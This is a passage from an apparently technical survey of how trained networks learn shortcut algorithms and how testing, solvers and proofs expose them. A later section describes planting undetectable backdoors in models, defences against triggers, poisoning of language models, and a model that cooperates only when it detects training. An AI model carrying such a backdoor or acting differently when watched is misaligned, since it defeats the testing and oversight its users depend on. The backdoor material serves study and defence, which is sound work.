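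Most rules had only about three runs each. If a second method appeared in a third of runs, it would be absent from all three 30% of the time. Waves also explained only 42% to 68% of the variation in the logits under most rules. In the Adam networks, with or without equalised signals, the fitted waves alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair. Most networks therefore share a main method, but the rest of their activity is less well understood.

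Schiffman found the same kind of partial agreement in three transformers trained on modular addition, which all used rotations but at different frequencies. Six language models from four families also used a single internal direction to choose between singular and plural verbs, and reversing the signal along it reversed their preference. This shows that they store the choice in a similar form, but not that they find the subject in the same way. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun could use the same direction, but it would wrongly choose a plural verb after "the key to the cabinets". *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) reports agreement in the weights themselves, where an average over ten runs showed the same pattern that had been interpreted as an algorithm.

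Any count of algorithms also depends on which ones are treated as distinct. McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition are two versions of one method. If they are counted as one, networks trained on this task look more uniform than if they are counted separately.

Sun and Toneva's method compares models without identifying their algorithms. They make variants of each model by changing components that do not matter for the task, then compare internal states. If two models share an algorithm, a variant of one should resemble the other model about as closely as it resembles its own original. They tested this on 600 networks they built to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using six known methods. Pairs of networks with the same method scored high, pairs with different sorting-based methods averaged 0.43, and pairs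 with one sorting-based and one counting-based method averaged 0.01. A measure like this could make it practical to count algorithms over many training runs, though someone would still have to determine which ones were shortcuts.

### Three proposed causes

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why training settles on shortcuts. They lead to different predictions about what would help.

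| Cause | More data of the same kind | More varied data | A larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut is simpler for the architecture | Little help | Helps if it rules out the shortcut | Could help or hurt |
| Important cases are rare or missing | Helps only if they sometimes occur | Helps | No clear effect |
| A misleading feature goes along with the right one | No help if they always agree | Helps if it separates them | No clear effect |

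There is strong evidence that models learn shortcuts when cases are missing from their training data. Charton's models learned many more divisors when the training pairs included more small numbers, although they had already trained on a constant supply of new pairs. Training does not have to include every case. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt, using functions that covered only a limited range of directions. Once that range was wide enough, the models did equally well on functions from outside it. But adding cases can also displace others. Lee and colleagues' sorting programs made more errors when given more lists with repeated symbols.

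About a quarter of the sorting networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained could sort lists of consecutive numbers, although such lists almost certainly never came up in training. Missing cases therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the shortcut. They made it possible, but the starting weights determined which networks learned it.

The evolved network ate every other item because its inputs were correlated, since shuffling the food and poison removed the shortcut. In the question-formation experiments, the two rules agreed on every training question, so more questions of that type could not have separated them. Changing the other sentences affected how likely the wrong rule was to be learned but did not eliminate it, as expected if the correlation in the questions remained.

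Simplicity is the hardest explanation to test, because it is easy to call a rule simple once a network has learned it. Architecture does limit which rules a network can learn. For example, none of the one-layer bracket networks learned the nesting rule. Within such limits, the same pressure can favour different rules. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers but nesting more common in networks with two. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the training settings.

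### Do larger models help?

The results on model size are mixed.

| Task | Change in size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers longer than those in training | More layers | Success becomes possible, then more common |
| Turning statements into questions | Three to six layers | Most runs always follow the main-clause rule, but some never do |
| Judging brackets | One to three layers | Nesting never appears with one layer and is more common with two than with three |
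| Sorting | Embedding width from 32 to 80 | The share of two-stage networks falls from all to none |
| Tracking permutations | Larger language models | Almost no effect on which mechanism they learn |
| Greatest common divisors in base 30 | 300,000 to 714 million weights | Almost no change in accuracy |

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks with one layer were perfect at the training lengths but failed on the longer numbers, however wide they were. With enough layers, the networks split into a group that succeeded on the longer numbers and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network of each size might see a sudden jump in ability even though the odds of success had changed gradually. On a counting task, wider networks did worse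 on average over some range of sizes.

For sorting, Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a wider embedding makes the shortcut easier to learn because it lets the network distinguish nearby numbers with smaller weights, so one attention layer is enough for the training lists. A harder task made the shortcut less common. When the same networks sorted numbers up to 64, nearly all were single-stage, but with numbers up to 512, most were two-stage.

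More capacity therefore helps when a smaller model cannot represent the intended algorithm or rarely learns it. It can hurt when it makes a shortcut easier to learn, and it does little when the training data do not favor the intended algorithm. Li and colleagues found that networks trained to track permutations could learn a different mechanism when only the order of the training data changed, so chance may matter more than size.

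### Sorting the cases

Some of the models are correct on every input that anyone has checked or covered with a proof. They include many of the networks that add by rotation, the retrained programs that count symbols and the corrected decision tree for Pong. Others, such as the original sorting programs that Lee and colleagues examined, are correct on common inputs but fail on scattered rare ones that nobody has described with a simple rule. Many fail on a kind of input that is easy to describe: divisors with a prime factor that does not divide the base, Collatz numbers with long loops, nested lists that are too long, or asthmatic patients sent home. A few fit none of these descriptions, such as the repaired sorting program that returns an empty list and is wrong on almost every input.

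The proportions in a tally of known cases don't show how often each outcome occurs. Failures are easier to find and publish when someone can describe where they occur, which may be why so many of the known ones can be described this way. Repeated training runs support narrower conclusions, such as the 74% rate for sorting networks under one set of starting conditions. They also show that a single run is weak evidence of what a training method usually produces. But nobody knows which settings are typical, and small changes moved the sorting rate from 0% to 100%.

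Counting is harder still for large language models, because training one many times is too expensive. Zhao and colleagues approximated repeated runs by resetting the last attention layer and the output weights of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, and training 80 copies further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When a tenth of the mixture was multiple-choice questions, some copies of the version with 0.5 billion weights scored close to zero because they could not follow the answer format, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Copies of the version with 1.5 billion weights all scored about 25% or higher. The experiment measured how reliably a model acquires an ability, but the researchers did not examine which algorithms the copies used. Because all the copies shared most of their starting weights, fully independent runs would probably differ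 more.

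## How well behavioural testing detects unintended algorithms

Behavioural testing means judging a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. It needs no access to the weights and works on models of any size, so it is the usual way to check a model. How well it detects an unintended algorithm depends on how often the algorithm fails and how the tester chooses the inputs.

### The limit of random tests

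Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of all inputs. One random input misses the failures with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent random inputs all miss them with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *p* is small, this is close to e^(−*pn*), and a 95% chance of finding at least one failure takes about 3/*p* tests.

One of the models that Lee and colleagues trained to count repeated symbols fails on 42 of the 335,922 possible lists, or about one in 8,000. A test of 1,000 random lists has an 88% chance of missing all 42. Having a 95% chance of finding at least one requires testing about 24,000. These figures are very different for other models.

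| Model | Inputs that fail | Random tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz model, base 24 | 243 in 100,000 | 1,200 |
| Sorting program, worst of five seeds | 20 in 19,530 | 2,900 |
| Sorting program, best of five seeds | 4 in 19,530 | 14,600 |
| Counting model | 42 in 335,922 | 24,000 |
| Ten-parameter network for the second-largest number | 1 in 13,000 | 39,000 |
| Single-stage sorting network, consecutive numbers only | 113 in 9 × 10¹⁹ | More than 2 × 10¹⁸ |

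The last figure is too high for the sorting network as a whole, because it also fails on other lists of closely spaced numbers. But no tester would come across 16 consecutive numbers by chance.

By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 random tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The counting model's failure rate is 24 times lower than that.

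Real test sets are seldom drawn uniformly from all possible inputs. If a generator first picks a random length from one to seven and then fills the list with random symbols, it will produce one of the six lists of seven identical symbols about once in 327,000 draws, compared with once in 56,000 if every list were equally likely. A test set from the same source as the training data also tends to miss the same cases, as the counting program's did.

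Failures that are rare in testing may be common in use. Someone who used the counting program on a sensor that mostly repeats the same reading would run into the error constantly.

### Choosing the inputs

A tester who suspects a particular kind of failure can do much better than chance. Testing the most extreme list, seven identical symbols, would have exposed the counting program on the first attempt, without any need to read its code.

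Charton tested the divisor models on about 1,000 pairs of numbers for each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100. Charton built each pair by drawing two numbers with no common factor and multiplying both by the chosen divisor. In contrast, 100,000 random pairs contain only about six whose greatest common divisor is 97.

For smaller divisors, however, the random pairs included many failures. About 500 pairs had 11 as their greatest common divisor, and the base-420 model got nearly all of these wrong. The overall accuracy of 96.8% hid this because it averaged over all the divisors. Counting the errors separately for each answer would have revealed much of the pattern without a new test set.

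Tests on longer inputs exposed unintended algorithms in many of the networks that sort lists or track a changing state. But failure on longer inputs is weak evidence about which algorithm a network uses, because networks that combine permutations in pairs, a method that is sound at any length, also fail beyond their training lengths. The counting program fails on inputs of permitted length, so longer inputs would be unnecessary to reveal its failures.

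Another kind of test changes one feature that was correlated with the right answer in training. Two rules that had produced the same behaviour in training produced different behaviour when testers moved the stars and moons, shuffled the food and poison, or stopped the opponent's paddle in Pong. The tester needs to know which feature to change and be able to change it. In the pneumonia data, that feature was hospital treatment, which nobody could ethically withhold to test a model.

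### Exhaustive checks and solvers

Running a model on every permitted input shows whether its outputs are correct for all of those inputs. Lee and colleagues did this for their counting and sorting models, but the number of inputs grows quickly with list length. With six symbols, there are 335,922 lists of up to seven symbols and 2.6 billion of up to twelve. The divisor models have a trillion possible input pairs.

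A solver can search for failures without trying every input. Lee and colleagues used software that translates a model's operations and weights into logical constraints and uses the Z3 solver to check whether any input of a given length breaks the task's rules. Because the translation could contain mistakes, they accepted a failure only after confirming it by running the extracted program on that input. The software reads the weights, so this is not purely behavioural testing, but it doesn't require anyone to understand them.

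Checks found simple failures in programs that had scored well. The reversal program, which got 99.79% of answers entirely right, returned 3, 3, 3 for the list 3, 1, 3. The best addition program, which got 76.30% entirely right, returned 31 for 19 + 22.

The solver was not always faster than testing every input. For one program, it took about 100 minutes to search lists of six symbols and did not finish searching lists of seven within eight hours. The researchers instead ran the program on all 279,936 lists of seven and found no errors.

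A solver checks only the rules people give it. The rules for ranking symbols by frequency did not cover the order of tied symbols, so a program that got every tie wrong could have passed. A similar gap let a repaired sorting program pass even though it returned an empty list.

### What exposed the known cases

| Model | Test it passed | What exposed the problem | Could behaviour alone have exposed it? |
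|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 100% on sampled lists | A solver | Yes, by running every list |
| Divisor model, base 420 | 96.8% on random pairs | Equal numbers of cases per divisor | Yes, and it did |
| Single-stage sorting networks | 100% on random lists | Longer lists and consecutive numbers | Yes, and it did |
| Bracket model | Ordinary flat and nested lists | Predictions from its circuit | Probably for long lists, less likely for stray brackets |
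| Pong agents | High scores against the usual opponent | A decision tree, then an invisible paddle | Yes, and an earlier study had found strong hints |
| Pneumonia models | AUC of up to 0.86 on held-out patients | A readable rule about asthma | Not without withholding treatment |
| Programs that discard part of a cache | A score of 95.6, close to the full cache's 95.7 | A count of the tokens they kept | Yes, and it did |
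| Addition by the pizza method | 100% on held-out pairs | Analysis of the network's internals | Not from the answers, which are all correct |

In most of these cases, a behavioural test would have detected the unintended algorithm, but someone would first have needed a way to work out what to test.

Charton used the mathematics of divisibility to work out the rules behind the divisor models' answers. Conditions for this approach were unusually good because the right answers were exact, new inputs were easy to generate, and the mathematics helped identify which properties of a pair of numbers might matter.

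Theory was less helpful for the bracket model, because nothing about nested lists suggests that a bracket in an earlier comment should change how a list ends. Gao and colleagues thought of testing this because the circuit averages over all the preceding text. Dense models whose circuits they had not traced also failed their test with long lists, so reading one model can supply a behavioural test for many others. Reading the Pong tree likewise supplied a test for agents that play from the screen's pixels.

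Behavioural evidence has an advantage because a wrong answer is a failure however the tester found the input that produced it, while a reading of the model's solution may be mistaken, as several plausible readings have been.

### When the answers are all correct

Tests that look for wrong answers can't detect an unintended algorithm that is always correct. If a model will only receive inputs on which someone has already checked its answers, its users don't need to know how it works. For example, a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a user can check them all.

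A program's method starts to matter on inputs beyond those checked. For example, the retrained counting program that relies partly on the sum of all its counts has weights that suit totals of up to 49, but there is no particular reason to expect them to suit larger totals.

The algorithm also matters if someone alters the model or uses its logits to measure confidence, because clock and pizza networks then behave differently even though their answers are identical. Finally, people may want the algorithm itself, as with the attention patterns that led to theorems about a group of symmetries.

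### Flaws planted to escape testing

Cryptography shows how badly testing can fail in the worst case. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model with a **backdoor**, a hidden mechanism that changes the decision when an applicant's details contain a secret signal. The company could then sell applicants instructions for guaranteeing approval by making tiny changes to their details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

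One version uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Without the key, no efficient procedure that only queries the model can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. If a random input contained a valid signature with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, random testing would need about 10³⁹ tests for a 95% chance of finding one. Even someone who has seen several working inputs cannot produce a new one without the key.

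Inspecting the code might reveal the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result for two simple types of model, one built from random waves and the other from a single layer of random ReLU neurons. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient procedure can then distinguish the altered model from one trained honestly, whether by testing it or by reading its weights, even with the training data available.

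The proofs rely on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, and the stronger result does not cover transformers. Some partial remedies do not require detection. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. It could also add random noise to each application before the model evaluates it. This disrupts small signals, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can plan for it. Further training is less reliable because the signature version can be built to survive it.

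### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

The bank may not need to find the backdoor in advance if it can recognise a suspicious application. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier problem as a game:

1. An attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
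3. The attacker alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction *ε* of inputs overall.
4. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice in step 2 is essential because an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose the original and altered functions to make the two cases look exactly alike.

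If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends on the **VC dimension** of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "answer yes above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any one number yes or no, but they can't label a smaller number yes and a larger one no. For a class with VC dimension *d*, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

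1 − (a constant) × *dε*,

or one half, from guessing, if that is larger. Detection is therefore reliable when the alteration affects far fewer than one in *d* inputs.

The defender wins by learning the function again. It draws a set of examples from the function it received, small enough that the set probably contains no altered inputs, and uses them to predict the answer for the suspicious input. It repeats this many times with new examples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the function's own answer. This works because a function that changes its answer on so few inputs must be unusual for its class, and relearning tends to produce a more typical one.

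The defence can take exponential time, but it is practical for classes of functions that are easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of reasonable size. Their attacker scrambles the altered circuit so thoroughly that a defender who inspects its workings learns nothing beyond its behaviour.

A much quicker defence for decision trees is to count the questions on the path to an answer. Suppose every input is equally likely, each question has two answers, and no path repeats a question. A random input then reaches a given leaf at depth *t* with probability 1/2^*t*. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching a leaf at depth 20 or more is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, so the trigger almost certainly reached a shallower leaf in the original tree.

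Suppose the attacker can change the answers to at most one input in 2⁵⁰. Every input that follows the trigger's path in both trees also changes its answer, so the depths of the trigger's leaves in the two trees must add up to at least 50 to keep the number of such inputs within the limit. The trigger's leaf in the altered tree must therefore be more than 30 questions deep, and fewer than one random input in two million would land that deep in the original. Inspecting the trigger's path is enough to raise suspicion, while random testing would need more than 10¹⁵ inputs to find the change.

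Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the way the model reaches its answer. The defence doesn't carry over easily to other models. For example, suppose a formula returns 1 when its last two inputs are both 1, and an altered version also returns 1 when every input except the last is 1. The two disagree on only one input, the trigger. When the altered formula is written plainly, one part switches on almost only for the trigger, so a defender could watch that part. But Thomas Read found an equivalent formula in which every combination of inputs to each step occurs at least an eighth of the time, so no step looks unusual.

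### Why planted flaws differ from learned ones

These constructions all need someone who holds a secret and works to hide it, and ordinary training has no such person. Many of the shortcuts it produces fail on a kind of input that is easy to describe, a pattern of failure that an attacker would avoid.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes part of this difference precise. Suppose an attacker can install a backdoor only through the labels of training examples and cannot tamper with the weights or random numbers. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

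Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both attacker and defender succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but did no better than chance when recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem. The argument suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to hide a cryptographic rule, since training also has to learn from examples. But the argument assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and finding those is the main difficulty with an unknown shortcut.

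Learned flaws are also harder to handle because retraining may reproduce them. All 100 copies of BERT failed on nearly every passive sentence, so a majority vote among them would have produced the wrong answers. In a similar vote among one set of sorting networks, 74% would have used the shortcut.

Christiano and colleagues recognise this weakness. They study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates only when it detects signs of training. Such a flaw would arise from the same kind of learning that the voting defence uses, so they consider mechanistic defences more promising. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling but could well produce networks that are hard to read in a looser sense. In that case, a defender would at least have the training data and a record of the training process, which the victim of a planted backdoor may lack.

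### Proofs of accuracy from readings

Reading a model's solution can also support a guarantee that covers every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers from different random seeds to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single attention head and no feed-forward layer. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

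The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4 on average. For 40, 40, 40 and 41, the 41 therefore gets about 53% of the attention, slightly more than the three 40s combined.

Gross and colleagues turned this reading into a proof by writing programs that take a model's weights and calculate a lower bound on its accuracy. The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Others use the reading to skip most of that work, but they have to use the worst case for anything the reading doesn't explain.

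| Proof | Knowledge of the model used | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | How its parts combine | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full reading | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof, so named because its computation grows with the cube of the range of numbers, checks only lists made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Gross and colleagues showed that if the model is right on all the relevant lists of this kind, it must also be right on a list that mixes their other numbers. The proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

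The sub-cubic proof is looser because it also approximates how the head assigns attention and copies numbers. Without a trick for combining the errors more tightly, its guarantee fell to 34.9%. Some other variants guaranteed almost nothing. Many small unexplained errors partly cancel in the real model, but a proof must allow for all of them pointing the same way, which weakens the guarantee. If 100 parts were each off by one unit in a random direction, their total would typically be off by about 10, but it could be off by as much as 100.

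This makes the method a demanding test of an interpretation. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were tighter for models that matched the simplified account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging both the accuracy and the simplicity of any explanation of a model's mechanism. The proofs are less useful for finding shortcuts. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on almost one input in 20, which is nearly 400 times as much room as the counting model's 42 failures would need. The proof also doesn't identify which inputs fail.

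Progress since then has been mostly on small models. For networks that combine permutations, Wu and colleagues used their reading of the network to construct an idealised version and calculated the margin by which it favours the right answer. They then bounded how much the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be right whenever the margin is larger than this bound. The proof ran three times faster than brute force, a much smaller improvement than for the largest-number task.

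*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program over a stated set of inputs, and the solver can return a counterexample if it does not. Attempts to find suitable circuits in trained models failed, so the researchers built circuits that a solver could check. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention that hold for all small changes to a given input, which covers more than a single example but far less than the whole range of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proofs of accuracy and methods that find circuits with guarantees are still limited to small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers.

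Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. Wu and colleagues' mechanistic estimates for networks with random weights take this approach. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough required precision, their method can match the precision of sampling while reducing computation by a factor equal to the network's width. Their proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLUs.

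Estimates calculated from the weights have the largest advantage for rare events, which random testing handles worst. Sampling needs about 3/*p* tests to see an event of probability *p*, whereas the calculation doesn't require observing the event. If this method worked for trained networks, it could measure failure rates too low for any test set to reveal.
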